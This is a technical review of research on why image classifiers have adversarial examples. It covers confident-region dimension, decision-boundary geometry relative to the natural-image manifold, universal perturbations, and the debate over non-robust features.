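Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that the fundamental cause of adversarial examples is the high dimension of the regions a classifier confidently assigns to each class. They call these regions perceptual manifolds and usually set the confidence threshold at 90%. To sample a region, they start with random noise whose pixel values are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They then follow the gradient that raises the probability of the target class, clipping pixel values to the valid range, and stop once the probability exceeds the threshold. They collected up to a million samples per class.

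Their main measure is the participation ratio. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the samples along their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions ordered from the most variation to the least. The participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. If one direction has 90% of the variance and ten others have 1% each, the ratio is only 1.2, so the ratio mostly counts directions with a large share of the variance.

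The other measure estimates the dimension from the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds m with probability m^(−d), so it is typically about 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension. With fewer samples the estimate is too low, so the large values in the table are lower bounds.

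| Network and input | Pixel values | PR, confident region | PR, photographs | Neighbour estimate, confident region | Neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | at least 412 | 21 to 23 |
| CLIP, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
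| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues defined a caption's region as all images whose cosine similarity with the caption is at least 0.6, about twice what real photographs usually reach. As a control, they used the nonsense caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its region had almost the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples from both looked like static. The dimension of CLIP's regions therefore does not depend on the caption's meaning.

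They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust accuracy. More robust networks had regions of lower dimension. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy to about 250 for the most robust ones. ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

Samples from most regions looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. In samples from a network with 71% robust accuracy, people could make out a horse, a dog and a deer, whose regions had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, every region had a participation ratio of at least 1,397 and no sample was recognisable.

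### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with more dimensions fills more of the input space, so any image is closer to it. They illustrate this with a simple model in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

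where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. In each of them, the point and the ellipsoid's centre are at independent random positions between 0 and 1, and the squared difference between two such positions averages 1/6. The second term is zero if the ellipsoid is large enough to reach the point in its own d directions.

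For CIFAR-10 images, D is 3,072. With d = 20, the first term, (D − d)/6, is 3,052/6, or about 509, and its square root gives a distance of 22.6. Two random points are also about 22.6 apart, so a random point is hardly closer to a 20-dimensional region than to another random point. With d = 3,060, the first term is 12/6 = 2, which gives a distance of 1.4.

The second term can make the distance much larger. Salvatore and colleagues simulated ellipsoids with about the volume they estimated for an ordinary network's region. The squared distance for the full-dimensional ones was about 50, or a distance of about 7. The model shows how missing dimensions can keep a region far away, but it does not explain why real regions come so close to photographs.

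Measurements on the 18 networks followed the predicted trend. The search moved an average squared distance of about 600 from noise to reach the confident regions of lowest dimension, and this distance approached zero for those of highest dimension. Searches that started from photographs covered slightly shorter distances, and the order of the networks was much the same.

### Dimension is not volume

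Strictly, every confident region has as many dimensions as the input space (3,072 for CIFAR-10), whether or not the network is robust. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixel values, so if an image gets more than 90% confidence, all sufficiently similar images do too. These images form a small ball around it, and a ball has as many dimensions as the space that contains it. The participation ratio does differ between networks, since it depends on how the samples are spread.

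Salvatore and colleagues use the term "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network would confidently accept exponentially many images that people would not. But volume also depends on a region's width in each direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.99 has only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume of a cube with sides of 1. Ten regions that do not overlap cannot each fill nearly all of the input space, even if each has a participation ratio of 3,060. If one class's region did fill most of the space, most random noise images would be inside it, and no search would be necessary.

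A region can also be close to every image without having much volume, for example if it consists of thin, closely spaced sheets running through the whole space. Distance matters more than volume for adversarial examples, so the theory does not depend on its claim about exponentially many images.

### How much of the dimension comes from the noise

The high participation ratios may largely reflect the noise from which the searches started. For N samples of noise with D values each, the expected participation ratio is about DN/(N + D + 1). With a million samples, this is about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 images and 130,800 for 224 by 224 images, almost the same as the ratios measured for ordinary networks. Samples from ordinary networks also had the flat frequency spectrum of random noise, whereas photographs vary mostly in broad, smooth patterns. The search apparently stopped after a short move, so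 the samples kept nearly all the variation of their starting points.

Other starting points could give very different results for the same region. Gradient ascent without added randomness always follows the same path from the same image, so a million searches from one grey image would all end at the same point. Starting from plain images of different colours would introduce variation in only three directions. The gibberish caption does not rule out this dependence on the starting points, because samples that keep the variation of their starting noise would have similar participation ratios for any caption.

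The results show that an ordinary network's confident regions pass close to nearly every noise image. They also mean that participation ratio and distance are not independent evidence. In the most robust networks, the search moved a squared distance of about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random noise images. Such a long move can replace most of the original noise with patterns the network associates with the class, which by itself would lower the participation ratio. Salvatore and colleagues also sometimes had to add momentum or extra noise to the search, mostly for the more robust networks, which makes the ratios harder to compare.

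The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figures of 10 to 20 describe collections of photographs, not every image that a person would confidently recognise. A person still sees a cat through faint noise, so the human region, strictly speaking, also has the full number of dimensions. Such noise would raise the participation ratio only slightly, from 10 to about 12 if it had a tenth of the photographs' total variance. The ratio for everything that people would accept as a cat is unknown, because nobody can run a gradient search on a person. The samples from ordinary networks are still strong evidence of a mismatch, because people see only static in them.

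Fort and colleagues reported an average participation ratio of 260 for CIFAR-10 classes in 2022, but the later figure is 10. They also reported that about 98 principal directions hold 90% of a class's variance, so the ratio can be at most 98/0.9², or about 121. The figure of 260 therefore cannot come from the same formula and the same data, and 10 is more plausible. With either figure, photographs vary in far fewer directions than noise does.

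### Whether lower dimension makes a network robust

The correlation across 18 networks does not show that lowering the dimension makes a network robust. Adversarial training moves decision boundaries further from photographs. It could also make a search from noise travel further, which would lower the participation ratio as a side effect.

Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers indicate that lower-dimensional confident regions are not enough to make a network robust, at least when dimension is measured with random slices. Networks trained on shuffled labels had such regions in the slicing experiments, yet Fort found networks trained this way easier to attack with multi-attacks than networks trained on real labels. The two experiments used different networks, so measuring both properties in the same networks would give stronger evidence.

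The slicing experiments also found the opposite correlation, in which networks more robust to noise and other corruptions had higher-dimensional regions. This does not directly contradict the other result, because those networks had ordinary training, and random corruption is a much easier test than an attack designed for the network. The methods also measure different things. A slice can intersect a region at any distance from the starting image, whereas the sampling method stops at the first point that reaches the threshold.

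Salvatore and colleagues claim that low dimension is necessary for robustness, but not that it is sufficient. Their results are consistent with this, since none of the 18 networks combined high robust accuracy with a participation ratio near 3,072. But none of the networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its regions. A direct test would train a network to do this without using adversarial examples, and then measure whether robust accuracy improved.

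## Whether adversarial examples lie on or off the surface of natural images

Photographs vary in so few directions that researchers often assume they lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, the natural-image manifold, in the space of all pixel arrays. Moving along this surface turns one plausible photograph into another, for example by dimming the light or turning a dog's head. Moving off it adds something that no camera would record, such as a faint pattern of static. If CIFAR-10 photographs formed a 20-dimensional surface, its co-dimension, the number of independent directions that lead off it, would be 3,052.

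Training and test images all lie near the manifold of natural images, so they test a classifier's decision boundary only where it crosses that manifold. Off the manifold, the boundary can run anywhere, including very close to natural images. Several accounts of adversarial examples start from this fact but differ on why training puts the boundary so close to those images.

### Data on a line

Take images made of just two numbers, x and z, and suppose that z is 0 in every real image. The manifold is then the x-axis. One class has x between −3 and −1, and the other has x between 1 and 3. The upright boundary x = 0 separates them, and so does the tilted boundary

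x cos θ + z sin θ = 0

for any tilt θ below 90 degrees, because the sign of the score depends only on x when z is 0. The distance from a real image to this boundary is |x| cos θ.

| Tilt θ | Errors on real images | Distance from (2, 0) to the boundary | Distance along the x-axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | none | 2 | 2 |
| 60° | none | 1 | 2 |
| 80° | none | 0.35 | 2 |
| 89° | none | 0.035 | 2 |

At 89 degrees, the shortest perturbation points almost straight off the line, and no test on real images would reveal the problem.

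### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin argue that training tilts boundaries in this way when it overfits, meaning that it fits accidents of the training images. Real data usually vary a little even in their flattest directions. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with variance 1 along x and variance v along z. Tilting the boundary from θ₁ to θ₂ then changes the labels of a share

(1/π) · [arctan(√v · tan θ₂) − arctan(√v · tan θ₁)]

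of the images. With v at one millionth, a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image.

Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, and measured each one's tilt as its angle from the classifier that picks the class with the nearer average image. Strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, kept the angle at about 4 degrees, while very weak regularisation let it reach 83 degrees. The error rate on test digits was lowest at a level between these. With weaker regularisation than that, the classifier fitted the training digits almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, and it relied on directions in which digits hardly vary. Its adversarial perturbations looked like random noise, as they do for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin therefore suggest that deep networks have a non-linear form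 of the same overfitting.

The classifiers never tilted along directions in which the digits do not vary at all, since tilting that way cannot help to fit any training image. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the data to vary equally in all principal directions, the classifier's error rate was only 1.5%, but changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its predictions. The rescaling had magnified tiny rounding errors into directions of variation that the classifier relied on.

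### Co-dimension and sampling density

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to the number of directions that lead off the manifold. To withstand every perturbation of length up to e, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius e around the manifold. The tube has as many dimensions as the whole space, but ordinary training images sample only its core.

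Adversarial training adds examples in balls around the training images, but these balls fill little of the tube around the surface. Suppose the surface is a flat two-dimensional sheet in n dimensions, and the training points form a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet. The balls then fill at most π/n of the tube, which is 0.1% for n = 3,072.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, can avoid this problem. If all the data lie in one plane, moving an image a distance h perpendicular to the plane adds h² to its squared distance from every training image, so the closest training image and the label stay the same.

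Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, sampled densely. As they added dimensions in which every data point was zero, ordinary networks became steadily easier to attack. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled the resulting adversarial examples almost perfectly. In another test, the classes were two parallel sheets 2 units apart. A network adversarially trained on 450 points, with perturbations of length 1, still failed against shorter perturbations. Even with 6,498 points, it was less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. But these attacks were designed for the networks, and an attack designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers did succeed on MNIST.

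They also measured how close the perturbations on the circles were to being perpendicular to the manifold. The last column of the table gives the values for random directions.

| Co-dimension | Adversarial perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At high co-dimension, nearly every direction is close to perpendicular, so the measurement is weak evidence there. At low co-dimension, the direction from one circle straight towards the other is also perpendicular to the circle, so even an ideal boundary would give a high figure. The steady loss of robustness as dimensions were added is much better evidence for this account.

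### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that the boundary follows the whole manifold closely. In this model, training first pulls the boundary towards the manifold, which the paper calls clinging. It then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary to put each training image on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough because the class scores change steeply perpendicular to the manifold.

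The model predicts that adversarial perturbations are short, run roughly perpendicular to the manifold, and look like noise instead of the target class. It also predicts that adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. In small networks trained on data lying on a line in two dimensions or a sheet in three, Shamir and colleagues could watch the boundary cling to the data and then form dimples. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This fits the two phases, although the distance was already small before training.

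To test the model on real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. They found the directions in which the manifold extends near an image by making small changes to the code. They then compared the full length of each adversarial perturbation with the length of its component along the manifold, and ran attacks that could move only along the manifold. The table also gives the value expected for a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

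| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values, n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximated manifold, k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Full length divided by length along the manifold | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Increase in distance when the attack stays on the manifold | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
| Either ratio for a random subspace, √(n/k) | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Attacks along the manifold had to go much further, but so would attacks in a random subspace of that size, by the law Fawzi and colleagues found. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the perturbations lay off the manifold more than expected by chance. On MNIST they lay along it about twice as much as expected by chance. Shamir and colleagues suggest this is because even a linear classifier can recognise most digits. Overall, the results fit the simpler co-dimension account better. The perturbations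 are mostly off the manifold because most directions are, and there is little sign of the extra tendency towards perpendicular directions that the dimpled model assumes.

Shamir and colleagues also found that the part of the perturbation along the manifold produced only 2 to 8% of the change in class scores. This is not separate evidence, because if the scores are roughly linear and the perturbation follows their gradient, that part's share of the change equals its share of the perturbation's squared length, which was 3 to 7% here.

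The approximation is rough. The average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction was 7.88, while an adversarial perturbation was only about 0.3 long. On ImageNet the figures were 38.8 and about 0.15. The directions are therefore those at the reconstruction, which is much further from the original image than the adversarial example is. Still, the part of a perturbation along the manifold often made visual sense. When an attack changed an 8 into a 2, this part darkened the strokes that close the two loops.

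Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples in the decision boundary, forcing it into sharper turns. But when Paiton and colleagues later measured the boundary, they found that adversarial training made it flatter, both near images and between them.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

An attacker can choose to stay on the manifold, whether or not ordinary attacks leave it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built such an attack for a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. The attack changed the amount of each transformation instead of the pixels, so every result was another letter the program could draw. For real datasets, they trained a separate image generator on each class and searched its input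 codes in the same way.

Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold, though these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. As the number of training images grew from 250 to 40,000, both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors found by a directed search. Training on these examples improved accuracy on new letters, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on datasets where the generators approximated the manifold less well.

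By contrast, the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed as the test error fell. This is hard to explain if overfitting causes adversarial examples, because more data should reduce overfitting. It fits the co-dimension account, in which extra clean images still leave the space around the manifold unsampled.

Stutz and colleagues also report that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at a right angle. When they searched the letter manifold for the point closest to an adversarial example, they nearly always got the original image back. Random noise would give much the same result, because only six settings could vary in the search while the images had 784 pixels. On handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold with the 50 nearest training images, and a random perturbation would have about 97% of its length outside such a 50-dimensional subspace.

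These findings are consistent with the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on concentric spheres, where only one direction led off the manifold. A large co-dimension makes adversarial examples easy to find off the manifold, but they can also exist when the co-dimension is small.

### Excusable errors

Stutz and colleagues treated each class as a separate manifold, so they could not tell whether an altered image was close to actually being in another class. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a dataset for which this can be determined. Each image shows a curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a list of numbers and can work out the correct answer after any change to them. They call an error excusable if the image is close to the true boundary between the classes, so that a person might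 also get it wrong.

A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million images of 60 by 60 pixels, each used only once, labelled 98.75% of test images correctly. Many of its ordinary errors were on borderline images. A tiny change to the curve could change the correct label for 53% of the misclassified images, compared with 6% of images in general.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | none | 98.75% |
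| Clean images | strongest attack on the curve's numbers | 94.8% |
| Clean images | pixel changes with an L2 length of 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Images with added random noise | pixel changes with an L2 length of 0.15 | 92.84% |

The attack that changes the numbers defining the curve keeps the image on the manifold, and most of the errors it caused were on curves that people also find hard to judge. The pixel attack, whose changes are very hard to see at this size, worked on both easy and difficult curves. Kindermans and Staats say that training with noise "inflates" the manifold, because the network learns the correct label for images around it. This training removed nearly all the obvious mistakes.

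This strongly supports the co-dimension account, since sampling the space around the manifold removed most of the weakness. It also counts against overfitting as a general cause, because a network that sees 66 million images once each has little chance to memorise them. The boundary may still be tilted for some reason other than overfitting.

The fix does not fully work on photographs. Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the images, and doubled the length of the perturbation to keep the change per pixel the same. The noise-trained network's accuracy under attack was then 88.5%, even though it did better on clean images. They expect that a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would still have adversarial examples. A few of the remaining errors on curves were also far from the true boundary, so there may be other causes.

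### Local intrinsic dimensionality

If adversarial examples leave the manifold, it might be possible to detect them by the geometry of their surroundings. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a measure based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a two-dimensional sheet, doubling the distance gives four times as many neighbours, and in m dimensions it gives 2ᵐ times as many. With r₁ to r_k as the distances to the k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

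LID = −1 / [average of log(rᵢ / r_k)]

Ma and colleagues expected higher values for adversarial examples because their neighbours should come from more than one manifold. On CIFAR-10, a detector using these estimates ranked an example from a strong optimisation attack above a normal or noisy image 98.9% of the time. They also tried an attack designed to lower the estimate while changing the label, but it failed on at least 95.7% of images.

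*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) showed that how well the detector worked depended on how the attack was set up. It caught 89% of CIFAR-10 examples that barely crossed the boundary, but only 43% when the attack aimed for a more confident wrong answer, even after retraining on such examples. When it was trained on a mixture of confidence levels, detection stayed below 45% for every attack. An attack that favours changing few pixels escaped detection more than half the time even at low confidence. Lu and colleagues add that other researchers had already bypassed the original detector with high-confidence examples.

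An example just past the decision boundary probably has neighbours from both classes, which would raise the estimate, while one deep in the wrong region has neighbours mostly from the wrong class. The detector may therefore have measured closeness to the boundary. Its results are also weak evidence about the natural-image manifold, because Ma and colleagues calculated distances between the network's internal activations. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples began to stand out only in the last few layers, not in the pixels.

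### Estimating the manifold with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step, approximate the manifold better than older autoencoders. *GeoEdit* (2026) estimates the manifold's local directions by making many small random changes to the noise from which the model produces an image, then finding the principal directions in which the resulting images differ. The error of this estimate grows with the curvature of the manifold. One could then split an adversarial perturbation into its projection onto these directions and the remainder, but *GeoEdit* uses the method to edit images.

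In *MAD*, Elbrächter, Alberti and Santacesaria (2025) distinguish directions on the manifold from directions off it by how much the data vary along them. Their method treats small variations as noise off the manifold and removes them from generated images. By this definition, the low-variance directions in Tanay and Griffin's experiments would be off the manifold, although they contained enough information to fit the training digits.

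*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) uses the distinction to build attacks. It assumes that ordinary perturbations consist mostly of off-manifold components, which are specific to one network and so transfer poorly. It tries to suppress these components with simple operations such as resizing the image or reducing the number of brightness levels. But resizing mainly removes fine detail, so an attack may transfer better afterward because its patterns are smoother, not because it is closer to real photographs.

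*NatADiff* (2025) instead steers a diffusion model towards images where two classes meet. In the features a ResNet-50 computes just before its output, these adversarial images formed clusters between real images of the true class and those of the target class. This resembles the excusable errors on curves, but the features come from the network under attack, and two-dimensional plots of them can distort distances.

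Even with a perfect generator, researchers would still have to decide how thick the manifold should be. Kindermans and Staats point out that lenses and image compression leave traces in photographs. A manifold with no thickness excludes nearly every real photograph and nearly every adversarial example. If it is thick enough to include ordinary camera noise, it also includes many perturbations of the same strength, so the smallest adversarial examples may lie inside it.

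## What adversarial perturbations exploit in the data and the network

Most directions in pixel space lead off the natural-image manifold, but a network responds strongly to only a few of them. These sensitive directions are shared across many images and many networks, so accidents of one network's training cannot fully explain them. The directions may carry weak but real information about the classes. Networks may also represent more features than they have dimensions, so that the features interfere with one another.

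### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that adding a single faint pattern can change the labels of most photographs. Their algorithm builds the pattern, v, from a set of training images:

1. Start with v equal to zero and take the first image.
2. Add v to the image. If the label changes, go on to the next image.
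3. If it doesn't, use DeepFool to find the shortest extra perturbation that changes the label, and add it to v.
4. If v is now over the size limit, replace it with the closest pattern within the limit, and go on to the next image.

The algorithm repeats this until v changes the network's labels for a chosen share of the images. The table gives results using 10,000 training images, with each pixel value changed by at most 10 brightness levels. Each percentage is out of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, including some that the network had already mislabelled.

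| Network used to build the pattern | Labels changed on that network | Labels changed on the five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94% | 42 to 72% |
| CaffeNet | 93% | 40 to 74% |
| ResNet-152 | 84% | 46 to 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 79% | 39 to 46% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 56 to 73% |
| VGG-19 | 78% | 54 to 74% |

Even a pattern built from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. After VGG-F was trained further on images with such patterns added, a newly built pattern changed 76.2% of its labels, down from 93.7%. Repeating the process brought no more improvement.

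Universal patterns are much longer than minimal perturbations. In a version with an L2 limit, the pattern was 2,000 long, about 4% of an average image's length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random pattern would need to be about 20,000 long, which is √n times the length of a typical minimal perturbation. If the boundaries are roughly flat, a universal pattern only has to align with each image's shortest route to the boundary about ten times better than chance.

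A single "universal" perturbation can change the labels of many images because the shortest perturbations that take different images across the decision boundary have directions in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these shortest perturbations for many images on CaffeNet and found the 100 directions that best summarised them. A random pattern of length 2,000 built from these directions changed 38% of labels on new images, compared with 10% for a completely random pattern and 85% for the universal perturbation. Later work explained more of the effect by the directions in which the boundary curves near many images.

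The altered photographs mostly received one of a few dominant labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest have especially large decision regions. A linear classifier would behave similarly without that assumption, because adding the same perturbation v to every image changes each class's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the image. If v raises one class's score by enough more than the others, most images get that label.

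Universal perturbations have since become easier to make. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes one method that needs only a few images and another that needs none. *CD-UAP* (2020) lets the attacker choose which classes the perturbation affects. The usual limit on their size is still about 10/255, according to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021).

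Linear classifiers that correctly label the same training set must share some adversarial direction. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved this in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* by taking a suitable weighted average of the training images in each of two classes. Every such classifier gives one average a positive score and the other a negative score, so moving any image in the direction from the positive average to the negative one lowers its score on all of them. Charles et al. also proved similar results for classifiers trained on separate samples and for some two-layer ReLU networks. The theorem does not guarantee that the change is small, and the direction could be an obvious one, such as the difference between an average 3 and an average 7.

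### The directions a network uses to classify

In a two-class linear classifier, the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class is parallel to the weight vector, so removing that direction from the inputs would remove all the information the classifier uses. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) reports a similar overlap in deep networks between the directions that attacks exploit and those the network uses to classify.

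In one set of experiments, moving images along the directions in which a network's decision boundaries curve most changed the class scores, while moving them along the flattest directions hardly affected the scores. On one CIFAR-10 network, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes, a pattern from the high-curvature directions, caused a deer to be classified as a frog, and the same stripes had this effect on most other images. As the stripes grew stronger, the frog score followed almost the same curve for every image, differing only in its starting height. This suggests that the network adds up the evidence from such directions almost independently, which would explain why one pattern can work on many images.

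Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components along chosen directions. In many cases, a fairly small number of highly curved directions was enough for nearly the usual accuracy, including on test images, while the flattest directions were of little use. The subspaces that were most useful for classification also contained most of the length of adversarial perturbations. When they restricted DeepFool to a subspace, it found short perturbations only if that subspace was useful for classification.

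This limits defences that discard part of the image. Jetley and colleagues removed fine detail from 2,000 ImageNet photographs by shrinking and re-enlarging them before passing them to AlexNet. They used DeepFool perturbations made for AlexNet without this step, at their original length and at five and ten times that length.

| Image width after shrinking | Accuracy on clean images | Labels changed, original length | 5 times | 10 times |
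|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (not shrunk) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 33% | 94% | 98% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 36% | 89% | 96% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 42% | 75% | 88% |

Shrinking seems to help against the original perturbations, but these are at most 2.4% of an image's length. An attack designed for the network with the shrinking step was as effective as before.

These experiments show that suppressing a trained network's sensitive directions lowers its accuracy, but not that every accurate network must be equally sensitive to them. Jetley and colleagues attribute the problem to how the network responds to these directions, and adversarial training can change that response.

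### Useful features that a small change can reverse

If the sensitive directions help a network to label new photographs, they must carry information about the classes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this information is itself a cause of adversarial examples. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

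average of y · f(x) > 0

A feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker changes every image, within a size limit, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. A useful but non-robust feature meets only the first condition.

For example, suppose a pattern of length 1 has an average strength of +2 in dog pictures and −2 in cat pictures, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A much fainter pattern has average strengths of +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each pattern alone classifies 97.7% of pictures correctly and has a usefulness of 0.89. An attacker with an L2 limit of 0.5 can shift the strength of either pattern by 0.5, which lowers the usefulness of the strong pattern to 0.67 and that of the faint one to −3.6.

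Ordinary training does not inherently favor the strong pattern. If the strengths are normally distributed, the most accurate linear classifier weights each pattern by its average strength divided by its variance, which gives the faint pattern 20 times the weight of the strong one. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for data of this kind, adversarial training roughly amounts to setting a minimum variance, which reduces the weight of faint patterns.

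Tanay and Griffin had also found classifiers relying on directions with little variation, but theirs did so by overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that also help on new images:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by moving one place along the list of classes, so that every dog gets the target "frog".
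3. Alter each image, with an L2 limit of 0.5, so that the network gives it the target label. This is little more than two brightness steps per value.
4. Train a new network on the altered images, using the target classes as their labels.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Nearly all the training labels in step 4 look wrong to a person. The experiment also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs and birds, and limited the perturbations to an L2 norm of 3.

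| Training images and labels | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Shifting the labels is the stricter test. A network trained on dogs labelled "frog" would call every dog a frog if it learned from the visible content, and with every class shifted this way it would get almost every test image wrong. The network was right on 43.7% of test images, when guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations towards "frog" contained something that also occurs in real photographs of frogs.

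Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same features for both just before its output. Ordinary training on these new images gave 85.4% accuracy on normal test images and 48.2% under attacks of length 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for training on the original images. Changing only the data can therefore make a network more robust, although the adversarially trained network was more robust still, with 82.5% accuracy under the same attack.

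Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar features and so place their boundaries close together. Among five network designs, those that learned best from the images with shifted labels were also the ones to which the original network's adversarial examples transferred most often.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

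In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several published replies to the paper, Goh (2019) pointed out that the perturbations could also contain faint traces of robust features. Random labels remove the link between such a feature and the label, but an attack towards the new label can restore a little of it. Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to this effect. The version with shifted labels largely avoids the problem, because the visible features there are strongly associated with the wrong class.

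The definition of a non-robust feature is also too broad. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructs one by adding a fragile but useless feature to a robust and useful one. The sum meets the definition even though its fragile part does not help predict the class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this but note that such features could not have produced the result with shifted labels, because the attack would have reversed only the useless part and the new network would have learned to link the useful part with the wrong class.

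In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features. At each step, the attack follows the gradient that moves one network towards the target class, plus the average gradient that keeps ten other networks on the correct class. The examples should therefore exploit only weaknesses that the other ten networks lack. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with shifted labels. An example counted as transferring if a freshly trained network also gave it the target label.

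| Attack | Fooled the first network | Transferred | New network's accuracy, correct labels | New network's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The networks trained on these new examples learned to label dogs as frogs, as a person would if given the same labels. Adversarial examples can therefore exist without useful features, though those found by standard attacks usually have them. The table also shows that the preference for non-robust features depends on the attack. With the standard L-infinity attack, the new network's predictions matched the visible content more often than the perturbation.

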